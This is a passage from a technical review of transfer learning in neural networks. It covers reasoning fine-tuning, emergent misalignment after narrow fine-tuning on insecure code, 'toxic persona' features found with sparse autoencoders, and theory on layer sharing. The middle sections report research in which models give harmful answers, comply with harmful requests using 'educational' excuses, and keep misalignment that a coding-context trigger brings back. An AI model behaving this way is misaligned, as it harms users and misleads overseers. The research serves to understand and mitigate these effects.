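If training on question x changes how often the model chooses each strategy, the probabilities on another question x′ change too. With a single training question, the new probability is proportional to:

P_before(z | x′) · [P_after(z | x) / P_before(z | x)]^c

The exponent c measures how similar the model's representations of questions x and x′ are. Suppose the model has two strategies, and training raises its use of strategy 1 on x from 20% to 80%. If it used each strategy half the time on x′ before training, and c is 0.5, it will now use strategy 1 on x′ 80% of the time. This helps if x′ needs strategy 1 and hurts if it needs strategy 2. In this analysis, reinforcement learning can strengthen any strategy that produces correct answers, while supervised training strengthens only those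 in the demonstrations, so supervised training more easily suppresses a strategy that another task needs.

The equations assume fixed features and a shared list of strategies, which a real language model may not have. But they show how one change in how a model chooses strategies could improve its performance on some tasks and worsen it on others, even if the model learns no new strategy.

### When supervised training transfers

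Two studies from 2026 suggest that the poor transfer came partly from how researchers had set up supervised training. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced Huan and colleagues' result after one pass through 20,480 mathematics solutions. When they continued training to eight passes, performance on several other tasks fell at first, then rose above the base model's.

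They also varied the training data. One set kept only the final solutions to the mathematics problems and left out the long reasoning before them. Another replaced mathematics with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B:

| Training data | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
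| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with full reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics, final solutions only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Countdown with full reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Countdown contains no science or programming, so the gains on those tests probably come from general procedures such as trying an idea, checking it and going back. The extra computation from longer answers doesn't seem to be enough on its own, since a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the full mathematics reasoning kept writing long answers but gained little or nothing. Training on Countdown barely improved InternLM2.5-20B on competition mathematics, from 1.7% to 2.3%, perhaps because that model knew too little mathematics for the procedures to be useful.

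The same reasoning data made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. After training on full reasoning, 67.3% of responses to such requests contained excuses such as "for educational purposes", compared with 31.0% after training on final solutions only and 6.3% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own refusals. If they are right, the same habit improved science answers and weakened safety, but they did not locate it inside the model.

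Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, objected that reinforcement learning usually gets far more data than supervised training. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, for example, reinforcement learning used about 1.6 million of the model's own solutions, while supervised training made about 60,000 passes over a demonstration. Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised training on one correct solution per problem did worse. Supervised training did about as well as reinforcement learning when it used the same total number of solutions, about 138,000, of which 98,000 had wrong answers.

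The best mixture did even better, but 90% of its solutions came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning. The result shows that supervised training can pass on general reasoning if the data contains it, but does not establish that it could have replaced reinforcement learning in this experiment, since reinforcement learning had helped to find most of the solutions.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

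Training on one narrow task can also cause harmful behavior on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, without comments or explanations (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, *Nature*, 2026; first released in February 2025). As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests. But it also gave harmful answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

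They compared this model with three others. Training on secure code did not produce a similar effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Training a model to comply with harmful requests did not produce it either, and the insecure-code model usually still refused such requests.

In the third comparison, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. This model did not become broadly misaligned either. The code was the same, so learning to write it cannot be the whole cause of the misalignment. They suggest that the intent implied by the answers makes the difference, because secretly giving a user unsafe code suggests malice, while supplying it for a lesson does not.

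The effect also appeared in a base model, so it does not require the safety training that companies add later. But to get answers from it, Betley and colleagues had to put their questions inside a web-programming task, where harmful text and insecure code are sometimes hard to tell apart.

Format affected the result in other models too. GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave more harmful answers when it had to write them as Python strings. Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on number sequences that came from a model told to be evil and often included numbers such as 666. It gave harmful answers most often when the questions looked like the training examples. The harmful behavior therefore spreads broadly but unevenly, and a test in an ordinary conversation can underestimate it.

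### A persona feature shared by many tasks

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, proposed that this kind of training strengthens features that represent a type of character. They showed that the effect does not depend on code. Wrong advice in any of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, also caused it, as did reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. The reinforcement learning result suggests that the model already had a representation of broadly harmful behaviour that training could easily strengthen, because a reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written example.

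To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each direction d is a feature, and a is its strength. They trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using pretraining text, then searched its 2.1 million features for those that became stronger after training on wrong advice. From the 1,000 best candidates, they selected ten that could increase or reduce misalignment when they changed the model's vector to:

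h′ = h + s·d

A positive s strengthens the feature, and a negative one weakens it. The most effective feature responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it reduced harmful answers in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its strength also distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison.

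One proposed explanation is that a model can predict bad medical advice better by behaving more like a character who would give it. Training would therefore strengthen the feature that represents this character, which also affects the model's answers about money or marriage. This would explain the teaching experiment, where the insecure code could also come from a helpful teacher, so the model can predict it without behaving like a malicious character.

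The ten features have different effects. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm feature could cause factual errors. Wang and colleagues chose the features for their effect on misalignment, which leaves open whether other directions would work as well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying persona directions before any harmful training and comparing them with random ones.

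Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers harmful, while changing individual features in misaligned models brought them close to their original rates of harmful answers. The team also searched a million web documents for text related to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which supports the idea that fine-tuning strengthened something the models had learned in pretraining.

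### Other explanations

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct, rather than making one character stronger. The paper suggests testing between these explanations by training a model on harmful data while preserving how it answers questionnaires in different roles. If the assistant still shifts towards harmful characters, the shift does not require this damage.

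Another explanation is that ordinary training may find broad misalignment more easily, and so reach it before a narrow solution in which the model learns to write insecure code but otherwise stays the same. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes work that looks for such narrow solutions by penalising changes in the model's other outputs. The same paper notes that a rank-1 adapter can cause emergent misalignment. This adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors, so it can add only multiples of u to that layer's output. This is compatible with the persona explanation, because strengthening an existing feature requires only a small change.

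Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning changed a model's internal vectors in similar directions for training questions and unrelated test questions. They could also use the model's internal vectors before fine-tuning to partly predict how harmful its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Both results suggest that emergent misalignment depends on representations the model already shares between tasks, though similar changes alone do not show what those representations do.

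### How much retraining reverses the effect

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it further on good answers. After 35 steps on secure code, or about 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, even though the misalignment had come from training on code. However, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Writing insecure code and giving misaligned answers are therefore at least partly separate, as one would expect if the original training had both taught the model to write bad code and strengthened a general feature.

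In later work, a little retraining also greatly reduced misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a large drop after retraining on 40 examples, though further bad data could misalign the model again. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), most combinations of harmful and corrective data left little misalignment, whether or not the two came from related tasks.

A misaligned model can give few harmful answers to ordinary questions and still be misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, which reduced harmful answers almost to zero in the standard test. But when given a coding instruction like the one in its original training, the model still gave a substantial share of harmful answers to two of the eight questions. Retraining seems to have made the misalignment depend on context instead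 of removing it, much as an image classifier can stay sensitive to a coloured square that never appears in its new training data.

### A shared feature can spread a skill or a fault

The persona experiments give fairly direct evidence that tasks share an abstraction, because changing one feature affects answers on many subjects in models trained on different data. Strengthening a persona lets researchers predict only the general character of an answer, whereas Feucht and colleagues' arithmetic transfers let them predict the exact answer a model would give after they inserted a sum from another task. The autoencoder also covered only the middle layer, so the results do not rule out similar features in other layers.

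The evidence from mathematics is mostly behavioural. Countdown provides the strongest evidence for a reusable procedure, because its content overlaps so little with science questions, but nobody in these studies changed a feature for checking or backtracking and measured the effect on both tasks. One could find features that Countdown training strengthens, then weaken them while the model answers science questions, weakening random features as a control. If accuracy fell back to the base model's level, the gain would depend on those features. If the model's refusals also returned, the same features would be responsible for both the gain in accuracy and the loss of refusals, and an engineer could not restore the refusals without losing some of the accuracy.

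## What theory proves about sharing lower or upper layers

Experiments with copied layers rarely isolate one cause, but in a small enough mathematical model, researchers can calculate the effect of each choice exactly. Most such models have only two layers or no nonlinearity, so the results apply to large networks only by analogy.

### A limit on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier trained on source data can do on target data. It holds for every yes-or-no classifier f in a chosen set, such as all the functions that one network can compute:

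ε_T(f) ≤ ε_S(f) + ½d + λ

- ε_T(f) and ε_S(f) are the shares of target and source examples that f gets wrong.
- d is the distance between the two input distributions. Any two classifiers in the set disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The distance is twice the largest difference between those shares for any pair.
- λ is the best joint error, meaning the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in the set can reach.

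A researcher can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, though a finite sample adds another term to the bound. Estimating λ requires target labels. Wang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the source has the same inputs as the target but random labels. In that case d is zero, and the problem shows up only in the error terms.

Suppose the source error is 5%, half the distance is 0.10, and λ is 4%. The target error is then at most 19%, but it could be 3%. The bound is only an upper limit, so a high value does not predict harm. It also does not compare the target error with that of a network trained on the target alone, which is the comparison that defines negative transfer.

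Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target. When the source was books or DVDs, the estimated distance alone pushed the bound on target error above 50%, the error rate of random guessing. More distant sources still gave higher target errors, so the distance was useful for ranking sources even though the bound was too loose to predict an error rate.

They also derived a bound for training on source and target data together. Once there are C/A² labelled target examples, where C measures the complexity of the classifiers and A the total mismatch, ignoring the source gives the best guarantee. With values close to those of the reviews (C = 1,601 and A = 0.715), this happens at about 3,130 target examples, however much source data there is. Wang and colleagues found a similar change with photographs, where the same source helped when the target had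 no labels and hurt when half the target images were labelled.

### Spreading the cost of a representation

The domain-adaptation bound treats a network as a single function, so it cannot show which layers to keep. Another line of theory assumes that every task has the form g(h(x)), with the same lower layers h and a separate output layer g. The learner fits h on t source tasks with n examples each, freezes it, and trains a new g on m examples from the target task.

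Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, bounded how far the resulting target error can exceed the best possible one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is:

(1/ν) · √((C_h + t·C_g)/(nt)) + √(C_g/m)

C_h and C_g measure the complexity of the two parts, roughly the number of values to learn in each. The first term is the error from learning the representation from all nt source examples. The second is the error from learning the target's own output layer. A learner without source data has to learn both parts from m target examples, so its error is about √((C_h + C_g)/m).

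The remaining symbol, ν, measures the diversity of the source tasks. If no source task depends on some component of h, the learner cannot recover that component from the source data, and transfer does not help with a target task that needs it. When the output layers are linear, the source tasks' output weights must together span the feature space, so ten features require at least ten source tasks.

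The earlier paper *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) assumes instead that source and target tasks are drawn at random from one "environment" of tasks. In its bound for new tasks, the error from learning the representation shrinks with more source tasks but not with more examples per task, so the bound doesn't explain why a few large source tasks are so useful. Tripuraneni and colleagues get a bound that improves with both the number of tasks and the examples per task by assuming that the source tasks are diverse and that all tasks have the same input distribution.

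The experiments broadly support the idea that diversity helps transfer. Harun and colleagues found that networks trained on more classes had more transferable upper layers, and Jain and colleagues usually got worse results when they kept only the ImageNet classes related to the target.

The bound also assumes that the learner finds the best fit to its data, which gradient descent may not do. In some of Yosinski and colleagues' BnB networks, for example, training failed to find suitable upper layers that were known to exist. The theory also doesn't cover fine-tuning, which Tripuraneni and colleagues leave for future work.

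### A linear example with 1,000 inputs

Suppose that x contains 1,000 numbers, a matrix B turns them into 10 features, and the output is:

y = a·Bx

An engineer who keeps B only has to learn the 10 output weights in a. Without noise, ten examples are generally enough.

An engineer who keeps a and relearns B has 10,000 weights to train. The output depends on them only through the vector w = Bᵀa, since a·Bx = w·x. This vector has 1,000 entries, and B can be chosen to produce any w, so there are effectively 1,000 unknowns, as many as when training from scratch. For a similar model with yes-or-no labels, Tripuraneni and colleagues bound the error at about √(10/m) with the features and √(1,000/m) without them, where m is the number of target examples. Training without the features therefore needs about 100 times as many target examples for the same guarantee.

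Replacing the input side takes much less labelled data if the change is confined to a few known input directions. If B has to change along only five, for example, only five effective unknowns remain. Unlabelled data can also help. If the same 1,000 inputs arrive in a new order and each has a distinctive average value, an engineer can restore the order without labels.

Studies that successfully replaced the input side used one or both of these shortcuts. Artetxe and colleagues trained new embeddings on unlabelled Wikipedia text. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues needed to train only a small projector, because their vision encoder had already learned to process images.

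The linear example understates the benefit of keeping upper layers, because a linear output layer does nothing that the lower layer could not do itself, so keeping it cannot save any work. A nonlinear upper part can save a lot of work. For example, Feucht and colleagues' model answered questions about months with a general addition step. Adding between 1 and 12 months to each of the 12 months makes 144 questions. A network that can already add needs to learn only 35 facts, which are the number of each month (12 facts) and the month for each sum from 2 to 24 (23 facts).

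### When tuning the first layer is enough

Lee and colleagues supported their surgical fine-tuning experiments with theorems about a two-layer network:

f(x) = v·φ(Bx)

In the first two results, φ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the target inputs are Ax for an invertible matrix A and the labels stay the same, replacing the first layer B with BA⁻¹ exactly undoes the change, but replacing the last layer v may not be enough. For example, if A reverses the sign of every input and all the source features were positive, ReLU turns every target feature into zero, so no choice of v can recover the labels.

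If the inputs stay the same and every label is multiplied by t, replacing the last layer v with tv corrects the output. Replacing only the first layer may fail when t is negative, because ReLU features are never negative and positive output weights can't turn them into a negative output.

These results show which layer can correct a shift, but not how much data is needed to learn the correction. The linear example suggests that relearning the first layer could take as many examples as training from scratch when the matrix A is arbitrary and there is a single output.

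Lee and colleagues' main theorem does address small target datasets, but under narrower conditions. The network is linear and has learned the source task perfectly, and the same rule determines the labels in both tasks. Half of the target examples resemble the source examples, and the other half lie in new input directions at right angles to the source directions. There are fewer target examples than source directions but many more than new directions. The part of the proof about full fine-tuning also requires the network to have only one hidden unit.

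Under these conditions, training only the first layer reaches zero target loss with high probability, while the loss under full fine-tuning stays above zero throughout training. For example, with 1,000 source directions and five new ones, about 150 target examples are enough to make that probability at least 90%. The number of examples needed depends on the five new directions, not the 1,000 old ones, as with the confined change in the linear example.

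Full fine-tuning fails because v changes and no longer fits the unchanged part of B, as in Kumar and colleagues' feature distortion. Freezing v prevents this. The theorem does not quantify the error from full fine-tuning, which could be negligible in practice.

Lee and colleagues created shifts with a known location in a 26-layer image network by adding noise to one block's weights. When the noise was in the first block, retraining that block gave 92.5% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for retraining everything and 33.7% for retraining only the last layer. When the noise was in any other part, retraining only that part beat retraining everything by less than one percentage point. When the noise was in the last layer, retraining the block beneath it worked as well as retraining the last layer (92.0% against 91.8%), so lower layers can sometimes compensate for faulty upper ones.

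### Shared features in deep linear networks

A deep linear network can compute only linear functions, but researchers can describe exactly how its layers learn features. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, used such networks to study training on two tasks together, with shared inputs and hidden layers but separate outputs. They compared the lowest test error on task A when training with and without task B.

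In the simplest case, each task depends on one pattern in the input. The benefit to A then depends on each task's signal-to-noise ratio and on the overlap q between the two patterns, but not on the required outputs. Two tasks can therefore share features usefully even if they require different outputs, which supports the practice of replacing the output layer.

The analysis also explains how sharing can hurt. If both tasks have signal strength s, joint training replaces their two patterns with a shared pattern of strength s√(1 + q) and a pattern for the difference between the tasks, of strength s√(1 − q). With s = 1 and q = 0.6, the strengths are about 1.26 and 0.63. The network learns the shared pattern more easily, but the difference may be too weak to detect in the noise.

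For a network with 100 inputs and 50 outputs per task, a signal weaker than about 0.84 cannot be learned from its own task alone, but training jointly on a well-aligned second task can make it learnable. At a strength of 3, a poorly aligned second task interferes with learning, and at 100 both the help and the harm are tiny. Rosenstein and colleagues saw a comparable pattern in their meeting data, where both help and harm shrank as the number of target examples grew. Lampinen and Ganguli got similar results in simulations of nonlinear networks. Their theory covers joint training, not copying layers from a network that has already been trained.

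### When frozen features start to hurt

Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024), in *Features are fate*, analysed the usual order, in which a network learns the source first and the target afterwards. Source and target are linear functions of the same kind of input, separated by an angle θ. The source data are unlimited, and γ is the number of target examples divided by the number of inputs. Without noise, and with γ below 1, their formulas for the target error simplify to:

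- from scratch: 1 − γ
- with frozen features: sin²θ
- with fine-tuning: (1 − γ)(2 − 2cos θ)

The table applies these formulas to 1,000 inputs. A model that always answers zero has an error of 1.

| Angle | Target examples | From scratch | Frozen features | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 200 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 45° | 800 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 75° | 200 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.19 |
| 75° | 800 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.30 |

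Frozen features cause negative transfer once γ exceeds cos²θ. This threshold is 500 target examples at 45° and 67 at 75°. Fine-tuning helps if the angle is below 60° and hurts if it is above. The starting weights stop affecting the result when there are more examples than inputs, because only one solution then fits the data best and training reaches it from any starting point. Large networks usually have many solutions that fit, so their starting weights can still matter with more data. This may be why Yosinski and colleagues still saw a gain from transfer with 645,000 target images.

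Source and target inputs have the same distribution in every row of the table, so Ben-David and colleagues' distance d would be zero. Tahir and colleagues prove that several common distances between datasets can fail to predict transfer, and argue for comparing the features the target task requires with those the network has learned.

With noisy labels, the formulas give a positive transfer gain even from a completely unrelated source when γ is close to 1, because the network trained from scratch overfits badly. The gain vanishes in simulations that regularise this network suitably. Similarly, the gain that Stern and colleagues' language models got from cellular automata disappeared once the baseline had better starting weights.

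Frozen features are so harmful in this model because the network starts with tiny weights and keeps only one feature after source training, namely the answer to the source task. It is an extreme version of the tunnel in image classifiers. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, studied networks that strengthen the source feature without erasing the others. In their linear model with unlimited source data, the error with frozen features simplifies to:

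(1 − γ) · [1 − cos²θ · (1 − 1/(1 + χγ)²)]

χ measures how much source training strengthened the feature. This error never exceeds the error of training from scratch, 1 − γ. With 200 target examples, an angle of 75° and χ = 4, the error is 0.76, compared with 0.80 from scratch and 0.93 when only one feature remains. A dissimilar source therefore need not hurt if source training leaves the other features available.

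When source data are limited, the strengthened feature is partly noise, and Lauditi and colleagues found that this can cause negative transfer. They saw the same pattern with real images, where letting the features keep changing on the target task was often better.

A feature that is too strong can also hurt in a nonlinear network. In *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer*, Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) analysed a two-layer convolutional network with ReLU. Each input has one noise patch and one signal patch, and the source and target share part of the signal. They copied a fraction of the source filters, initialised the rest randomly, and trained them all on the target.

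Copying helps more when the common signal is strong, the source dataset is large and its noise is low. If the common signal is very weak, copying from even a well-trained source network can reduce target accuracy, because source training has made the copied weights large and they amplify the target's noise instead of the weak signal. Large weights are not harmful in general, since Raghu and colleagues' medical networks benefited from weights at the pretrained scale. The theorem assumes very small starting weights, which may account for the difference.

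Transfer looks even harder when compared with a strong baseline. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) compares it with optimally tuned ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. Under the paper's simplest assumptions, no method that uses only target data has a lower average error than ridge regression. If the source models have more weights than training examples, transfer can beat this baseline only by combining enough source models.

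### Learned routing and calls to modules

None of these results covers learned routing or calls to a trained module inside a large nonlinear network. They all fix in advance which part feeds which, so the learner only has to find weights. In a system such as c(x, m(u(x))), the learner also has to discover when to run the module m, how to prepare its input and how to use its output. A theorem about subroutine reuse would have to compare the data needed to learn these things with the data needed to learn m again. The count of 35 facts against 144 answers is such a comparison for month arithmetic, but it assumes that the network already sends its inputs to the adder.

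Both of Bahdanau and colleagues' layouts could fit the training questions, and which one the network learned depended on its starting probabilities. Csordás and colleagues' networks relearned later layers even though the old ones were suitable. To predict either result, a theorem would have to describe which solution gradient descent reaches when several fit the training data equally well, and counting examples would not be enough for that.
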